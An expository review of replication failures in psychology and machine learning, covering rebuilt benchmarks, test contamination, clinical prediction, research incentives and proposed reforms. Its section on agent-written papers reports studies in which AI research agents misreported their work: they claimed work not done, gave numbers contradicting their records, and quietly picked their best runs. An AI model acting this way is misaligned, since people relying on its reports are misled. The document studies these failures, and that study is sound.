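In the 2015 psychology project, the p-values of the failed replications were spread almost evenly, as they would be if most of those effects were absent. The replications found effects averaging 49% of the original size, and 36% succeeded. A similar success rate would be expected if every effect were real but half as large as published, since a replication with 92% power to detect the published effect has only about 39% power to detect one half that size. But the failed replications would then have found effects averaging about 31% of the original, whereas the 12 failures in the online experiments averaged only 3%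 to 5%.

A mixture of real and false findings fits better. If real effects shrink to between 60% and 69% of their published size and false ones vanish, an average of 49% implies that 18% to 29% of the original findings were false. About 43% to 46% of the replications would then be significant, more than the observed 36% but within the margin of error, which extends to 46%. Other mixtures would fit too, and this one assumes that false findings had the same average published size as true ones.

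Selection of whole studies explains a smaller share of the inflation in SCORE. A study with 206 observations, SCORE's median, has about 30% power to detect a true correlation of 0.10, and significant estimates from such studies will average 0.18. The published median was 0.25, so by this rough calculation selection of whole studies accounts for about half of the inflation. Studies smaller than the median exaggerate effects more, which would explain some of the rest. Flexible analysis, which adds a second round of selection inside each study, probably explains some too. The replications avoided both kinds of selection because teams fixed their analyses in advance and SCORE reported every finished result.

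In cancer biology, the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments. If all the original effects were real, publishing only significant results could explain a drop this large on its own only if the original experiments had about 7% power, barely above the 5% rate of significant results expected when there is no effect. Their median sample was eight, so very low power is possible. It is more likely that many of the effects were absent, or appeared only under conditions that the papers did not describe.

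## New test data in machine learning: which results carry over

Machine learning's closest equivalent to these replications is to collect new test examples and score the same models on them. Researchers can then check a score (this model labels 83% of images correctly), a ranking (this model beats that one) or a claim about the world beyond the benchmark (this model can tell which patients will recover). Rankings have usually held up better than scores, and claims about the world have held up worst.

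### Rebuilt image tests

ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for them. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labeling instructions and scored published models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. The order of the models barely changed, as these five from ImageNet show:

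| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test sets than older models did. Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. This is evidence that overfitting to the test set did not cause the losses. Researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, so if overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most.

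Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of correctly labeled photographs. The versions differed in the share of paid online workers who had agreed that a photograph showed its category. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test when average agreement was 93%, and about 12 points lower when it was 73%, close to the original's 71%. The way photographs were selected could therefore shift accuracy by about 14 points.

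Matching on agreement also relied on small samples. Only about ten workers rated each photograph, so some hard ones got high ratings by luck. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) estimated that correcting for this leaves only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop on ImageNet unexplained.

Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model of why the order survives when the scores do not. Suppose each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

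accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers every model's accuracy but leaves the order of skills alone. The table fits this fairly well. An increase in difficulty just large enough to take PNASNet from 82.9% to 72.2% would take ResNet-152 to 66% and AlexNet to 42%, and the measured figures were 67.0% and 44.0%.

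These models span a wide range of accuracy, so a nearly unchanged order is weak evidence that small leads carry over. PNASNet and NASNet-A were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one.

### Why reusing the test did so little harm

The rebuilt tests can't rule out that years of reusing the original tests inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the results would look the same if the new tests were harder. Checking this requires new examples from exactly the same source as the old ones.

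Kaggle competitions provide new test data because the organizers randomly divide each test set between the public leaderboard and the private final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the two scores were nearly equal. Among the top 10% of entries in the four busiest of these competitions, they differed by at most about a percentage point. In one of the four, the private scores were higher.

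The busiest competition had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test examples. A contestant who used that many random submissions in the majority-vote attack described earlier could have scored about 58% on a yes-or-no test of that size, despite a true accuracy of 50%. Nothing like that happened. Contestants were trying to build good models, and many may in effect have followed the Ladder's rule. Recht and colleagues also suggest that standard training methods produce models that make many of the same mistakes, so thousands of submissions may amount to far fewer independent chances to overfit the test set.

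Repeatedly using a small test set can still cause overfitting, as the theory predicts. In five of the accuracy competitions, public scores were well above private ones. One of these had not split its data randomly, and the others had very little test data, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. The study suggests using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but many language-model tests have a few hundred.

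Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. They chose each model's settings once by its score on separate validation data, as is standard, and once by its score on the test set. Tuning on the test set raised scores on all five tasks, but by less than the ordinary variation between data splits. The ranking hardly changed when every model was tuned this way, though the comparison is unfair if only one is.

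This experiment tests a mild case of what the theory describes. Each search tried 30 settings chosen at random, so no result guided the next attempt. Every model also had the same budget, which is often not true of published comparisons.

### The same designs on different data

Someone who proposes a new network design usually means that it learns better in general, and testing already trained models on new images can't check that. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, therefore trained nine well-known designs from scratch on a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. It has 1,000 categories, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. A program picked the images from the web by their captions, and nobody checked the labels.

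The nine designs ranked in the same order on the new dataset as on ImageNet. Accuracy was far lower, at about 60% for the best design and 40% for AlexNet, compared with 85% and 57% on ImageNet. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the relative gains of the other designs also matched.

Salaudeen and Hardt knew which order to expect and could have kept adjusting the settings until they got it, so they fixed the same tuning budget for every design in advance. The nine designs were milestones, mostly separated by large gains, so the result doesn't show that a typical half-point improvement would carry over. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the error bars of many of the best designs overlapped. Earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, which Salaudeen and Hardt discuss, found that ImageNet rankings did not replicate cleanly on some small,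 older datasets, although the correlation was strong.

The argument also requires the models to learn from the same data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) limits the case for benchmarks to reliably ranking models "trained on the same data across a set of related tasks". Companies train language models on different, mostly secret collections of text, some of which contain the test.

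### Test questions in the training data

Copies of a new benchmark quickly appear on web pages, in code repositories and on forums, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, so developers who train on web text have trouble keeping it out of their training data. A model that has seen the questions may be recalling the answers rather than working them out. This can change rankings as well as scores when it helps one model and not its rival.

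Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the effect with 1,205 new problems written to match GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used in the min-p dispute. They took more care than most people who rebuild tests to match the difficulty of the original. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones. People shown five problems, one of them new, picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so can't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

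Some later models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The worst lost about 8 points, and nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral families lost ground. With tests of this size, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 8 points is far outside the noise, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model is not. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to lose more (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests memorization.

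The strongest models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Models whose scores fell could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but solved more than half of them.

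Direct evidence of leaked questions has since become much stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (language models before any training to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with the reference solutions, and in one case it copied a spelling mistake. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

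The study then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong:

| Base model | Average score | Score with no credit for reproduced questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this is a worst case that assumes it would have failed every question it had memorized. Its GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17% because the lower score counts only correct answers to the 20% of questions it did not reproduce. It answered about 86% of those correctly. If they are typical, memorization added about 5 points to its score, not 74. They may not be typical, since the matching rule was strict and ERNIE may also have seen questions that it did not write out word for word. Its lead of about 5 points over the other models is therefore unsupported,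 and only new questions could show whether it is real.

Leaked test questions can also mislead researchers about training methods. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 models better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5's original training had probably included common tests such as MATH-500, and that the gains seldom appeared with Llama models. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The earlier groups may have measured their scores correctly, but the conclusion that random rewards teach a model to reason did not carry over.

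Coding agents show similar signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test by Lo and Lo (2026), who had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues showed that their new arithmetic problems were as easy as the originals, but nobody showed this for the altered programming tasks, so part of the drop may come from harder tasks. A more specific sign comes from 63 tasks in another benchmark. On nine of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that its instructions did not contain, while its predecessor did so on one. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a capable model could guess some of the rules, but the increase from one to nine is hard to explain by better guessing alone.

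### Refreshed and hidden tests

Benchmark developers try to avoid leaks by using new or private questions. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) regularly collects newly published text and measures how well base models predict it. The score is the size to which a model's predictions could compress the text, as a percentage of the original. The best of the 25 models in the main comparison reached 6.0% on text from July 2026. Models that compressed the text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, which has been public for years. This suggests that leaks have not destroyed MMLU's broad ranking of models. But larger models do better on both, so the correlation may be of little help in comparing two models of the same size.

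Scores on held-out tasks can agree closely with scores on public ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared the two for 25 ranked entries and found that they differed by 2.7 points on average. The rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87, which means that about 20 of the 300 pairs of entries were in the opposite order on the held-out tasks.

Even an uncontaminated ranking depends on how the test is run. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own rankings with those of HELM, an established evaluation project. Agreement was strong on ten benchmarks (an average correlation of 0.74) and weak on four with free-form answers (0.25), probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and the paper's did not. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so swapping two adjacent models in one ranking would cut a correlation from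 1 to 0.5. It is still plausible that different prompts weaken agreement, given how much the scoring code mattered for LLaMA.

### New patients

A stable ranking of models is of little use to a doctor, who needs correct predictions for patients from a different hospital or country than those in the study.

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud and colleagues tested whether prediction models stay accurate in new trials, using five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia with 1,513 patients in total. They trained models on more than 200 facts about each patient to predict who would improve within four weeks. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance*, the models were 66% to 77% accurate within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in the other trials.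 Models trained on four trials and tested on the fifth were only about 54% accurate.

Chekroud and colleagues attributed the failure to differences between the trials, one of which enrolled older adults and another young people in their first episode of psychosis. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler cause, that the models had too many inputs for so few patients. They pooled and mixed patients from 18 trials so that differences between trials could not matter, and trained models on 33 inputs. They then added between 104 and 184 columns of random numbers. Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, fell from 61% to 53% for one type of model and from 58% to 54% for another. Useless inputs are therefore enough to produce a failure like the one Chekroud and colleagues saw, although this doesn't prove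 that they caused that failure.

With only the 33 inputs, a combination of five models reached 60% to 63% on patients it had not trained on. Those figures may be slightly too high, because Hieronymus and colleagues chose the models' settings using all 18 trials and picked inputs that had already looked promising. Their best evidence is the 68% they got on three further trials kept out of training and tuning. Another team, in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained models on one group of patients and tested them on another (the groups had 594 and 323 people) and got 64% to 66%. So some prediction carries over to new patients, but it is weak and well short of the 77% that a single trial could suggest.

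Predicting remission is also different from predicting who needs the drug. In the 18 trials, 36% of the patients who took an antipsychotic and stayed for four weeks were in remission by then, compared with 31% of those on placebo. Most of the patients who reached remission on the drug would probably have done so without it. A model could predict remission accurately in every new trial by recognizing patients with mild symptoms, and still not help doctors decide whom to treat. To test whether a model helps with that decision, researchers would have to check whether the drug's advantage over placebo is larger among the patients the model picks out.

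## Incentives, and what tested remedies achieve

Few researchers who publish inflated results intend to deceive. Leaving out a benchmark or keeping the best of several runs can seem reasonable to the person doing it, and it makes a paper easier to publish.

### What researchers admit to

In a survey published in 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked academic psychologists in the United States whether they had ever engaged in any of ten questionable research practices. They promised some respondents a larger donation to charity for more honest answers, with honesty estimated by a scoring rule. In that group, 67% said they had failed to report all of a study's measures, 58% had looked at the results before deciding whether to collect more data, and 50% had reported only the studies that "worked". Only 1.7% admitted to falsifying data. People who admitted to a practice usually thought it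 was defensible.

Only 36% of the psychologists contacted for the first survey answered. If none of the others had ever left out a measure, the true share who had done so would be about 24%, and if all of them had, it would be about 88%. The questions also covered whole careers, so someone who did this once in 20 years counts the same as someone who does it in every paper. Fiedler and Schwarz (2016) reworded the questions for German psychologists, asked how often they used each practice, and concluded that the practices are much less common than the first survey suggested.

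Baker's 2016 survey for *Nature* has similar problems. Of 1,576 researchers, more than 70% had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. These figures, which Hicsonmez and colleagues call compelling, don't show how often experiments fail. If one attempt in ten failed, 72% of researchers would have had at least one failure after 12 attempts. The online questionnaire probably also attracted people who had had trouble reproducing results. The survey is more useful on causes. Over 60% of respondents said that pressure to publish and selective reporting often or always contribute to failures to reproduce.

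### How weak methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a model in which methods get worse although nobody cheats. It simulates 100 labs that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and publish only positive results. Each lab has a level of effort between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies:

false-positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

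Labs sometimes close, and the labs that have published most found new ones, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath started the labs at an effort of 75, with power fixed at 80%, and effort fell towards the minimum. The arithmetic for a single lab over 100 rounds shows why:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Hypotheses tested | Papers published | True findings among them |
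|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 27% | 80 | 26 | 6 |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 8 |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model of competing labs, the least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, but readers can't tell them apart from its 60 false ones. Having labs replicate each other's work, and penalizing those whose findings failed, slowed the decline in research quality but did not stop it.

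The model shows what would happen if careers depended almost entirely on the number of papers published. If that pressure were strong, replication rates should be falling, but SCORE found no change for papers from 2009 to 2018. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed 60 years of studies of statistical power in the behavioral sciences and found that average power to detect small effects had stayed at about 24%. Decades of advice to use larger samples therefore had little effect, but methods did not visibly deteriorate either, perhaps because they were already about as weak as reviewers would tolerate.

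Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines. A team that is half a point short of the best score a week before the deadline can try to close the gap by tuning its own method again, while the same effort spent on the baseline could only shrink the method's lead over it. Hicsonmez and colleagues say from experience that a record score published without code can keep later, lower-scoring methods from being published, and that reviewers reject simple methods for lacking novelty even when they beat the record.

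Reviewers have little chance of catching these problems. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks. The workload is also growing quickly, with submissions to the NeurIPS main program rising from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

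Luck in reviewing makes it worthwhile to submit more papers. At the 2014 NeurIPS conference, two groups of reviewers independently judged the same 10% of submissions, and *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* reports that they disagreed about 57% of the accepted papers. Two submissions with a 23% chance each have a 41% chance of at least one acceptance. Putting all the work into one careful paper is therefore the better choice only if it nearly doubles that paper's chances.

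### Papers written by agents

AI agents make papers much easier to produce, but so far many of their papers misreport the work behind them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and scientific computing. For each problem, the agents received a published paper, its code and data, and a follow-up idea from one of the paper's authors. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check.

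In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the agent's records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. A paper failed the check if it broke a single rule, but 104 papers would still have failed if passing 90% of the rules had been enough. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the newest models.

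GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for caution. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a judge from another company. The second judge ranked the agents' developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. If it had also passed twice as many of all 135 papers, about 93 would still have failed.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, metric or experiment. Searching the files for a reported number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these errors. They built a checker that also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right run. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable. However, it could certify only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too.

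AI agents also pick the best run, as people do. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed this. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists poorly chosen benchmarks and data leakage among the ways that systems that automate research can fail.

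### Preregistration and the Protzko retraction

Choosing the analysis in advance has the best evidence of any remedy, from the heart trials and registered reports described earlier, although neither comparison was randomized. Preregistration also restricts the analysis less than intended, since most of the preregistered articles that the Institute for Replication checked had departed from their plans.

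The best-known study meant to show that large samples, preregistration and shared methods make findings replicable has been retracted. In it, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories that had used all three practices. Replications gave a significant result 86% of the time, and when one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect averaged 97% of its original size.

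Bak-Coleman and Devezer then pointed out that the team had not preregistered the analysis behind this headline claim, although the article said it had. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in September 2024. Its editors also concluded that the team had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had misstated what the project was originally designed to test. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the false statements about preregistration but disputed the other criticisms.

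The retraction doesn't show that rigorous practices fail. But even without these faults, the study couldn't have shown which practice helped, or whether any did, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way. Large samples alone might explain much of the result, since studies with high power barely exaggerate effects.

A machine-learning team could explore freely and preregister only the final comparison, including the datasets, baselines, tuning budget and number of seeds. This would address a common objection to preregistration, that it gets in the way of exploration, which matters a great deal in machine learning because researchers find methods by trying things and reacting to the results. The team would need test data that it had not used while exploring. This approach takes more computing time, and the team risks losing a result it could otherwise have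 published.

### Code policies and checklists

Code policies seem to lead more authors to release their code. For its 2019 meeting, NeurIPS expected but did not require code with accepted papers that presented new algorithms. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74% in 2019. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because ICML, which only encouraged authors to submit code, reached 67% that year.

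Reviewers often did not look at the code released with a paper. At NeurIPS, they reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code, but they looked at it in only 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. The organizers saw no conclusive evidence that the program had improved the papers.

The gains may also have been temporary. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted papers with public code at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found a marked drop at all five in 2025. They appear to have collected the data around January 2026, when researchers had had only weeks to post code for the latest papers, which could explain some of the drop. But this timing can't explain the declines at CVPR and ICLR, which began in 2023.

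Help from the original authors may matter as much as code. When Raff tried to rebuild published methods, he succeeded for 85% of the papers whose authors helped him and 4% of those whose authors didn't reply. Authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to answer, so the gap probably overstates the effect of their help.

The evidence for checklists is weaker. NeurIPS 2019 required authors to state whether their papers included items such as error bars and a description of the experiments. Only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Authors said that error bars did not apply to 36% of papers, although they said that 87% clearly defined the statistics they reported.

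Conferences on language processing introduced a similar checklist. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) compared papers from before and after the change and found that the later ones gave more detail about settings and summary statistics. Authors could answer "no" to any item and still submit, and the conferences did not publish the answers with the papers.

Authors don't have to prove that their checklist answers are true. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a checklist verifies what an author intended but not what the author did, and that someone who made up the results could fill one in just as easily. Automated checks don't solve this. Dong and colleagues describe a test in which rewriting the explanations in NeurIPS checklists improved an AI assistant's ratings, although the papers had not changed. NeurIPS required a checklist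 in 2025, but the code audit by Iversen and colleagues still found problems in most of the papers it sampled from that year.

Checks work better when they have consequences. The STAI-X conference would not include a paper in its proceedings until its authors had resolved the problems found by Dong and colleagues' agent audit, and the authors dealt with every request. Later test audits of ten of the papers took a median of 40 minutes each. The human work is harder to scale, because reviewers had to approve every request and compare each regenerated plot with the printed one. The conference had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the problems authors would have fixed without the threat of exclusion.

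### Proposed conference reforms

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their experiment logs, along with the model's outputs and the code that scores them. Reviewers would then recalculate the published numbers without training a model. In a trial with five reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that someone could forge the outputs and that checking the logs does not fully prevent data leakage.

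There is some evidence that auditors judge papers more accurately when they have the files from the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a test on papers from automated research systems, in which auditors were right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time with the files. About half of the test cases were sound, so auditors who read only the manuscript did little better than guessing.

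Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues want conferences to create a track for refutations and link each criticized paper to its critique. Many corrections never enter the published literature. One researcher found that a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) had beaten only a badly tuned baseline. He described the problem on Twitter instead of writing a paper because he thought the field would not value one.

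The main objections to a refutations track are that it would attract nitpicking and personal attacks, and that refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues cite the critics of one defense against adversarial images, who later found errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues want the criticized authors to take part in the review, which should catch some mistakes but also gives those authors a chance to obstruct.

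NeurIPS is already trying part of this idea with the reproducibility track at its 2026 meeting. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. Papers must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Authors get the NeurIPS audience, but their papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, which weakens the incentive.

Authors submitting to the main program in 2026 could also label their work as a negative result, but NeurIPS (2026) sets a high bar for the significance and originality of these papers. A surprising failure of a famous method might pass, but an ordinary idea that didn't work probably won't. Publication bias consists largely of ordinary failures going unpublished, so the new category is unlikely to reduce it much.

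*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) proposes letting anyone check a published paper and submit a report for review. Successful checks would earn the paper one badge for rerunning the original code and another for writing new code. The journal would also link confirmed failures to the paper. A suggested six-month pilot with five to ten papers would measure how many people take part and how much time editors would spend.

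Such a system would create work for editors and might attract people who fake verifications to improve their CVs. It would also miss errors shared by the original and the check. López-Moreno and colleagues mention a graph-learning benchmark that contained wrong values for six years, and no rerun would have revealed them.

Outsiders also often can't rerun the largest experiments. SAI estimated that fully repeating one ICML paper would cost nearly $2.2 million, and companies often keep their data and code secret. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* notes that other teams reproduced systems as demanding as AlphaGo and BERT within months, but those systems were famous enough to justify the expense. For less famous work, outsiders may only be able to afford to check the logs and outputs, and conferences would have to persuade companies to release those too.
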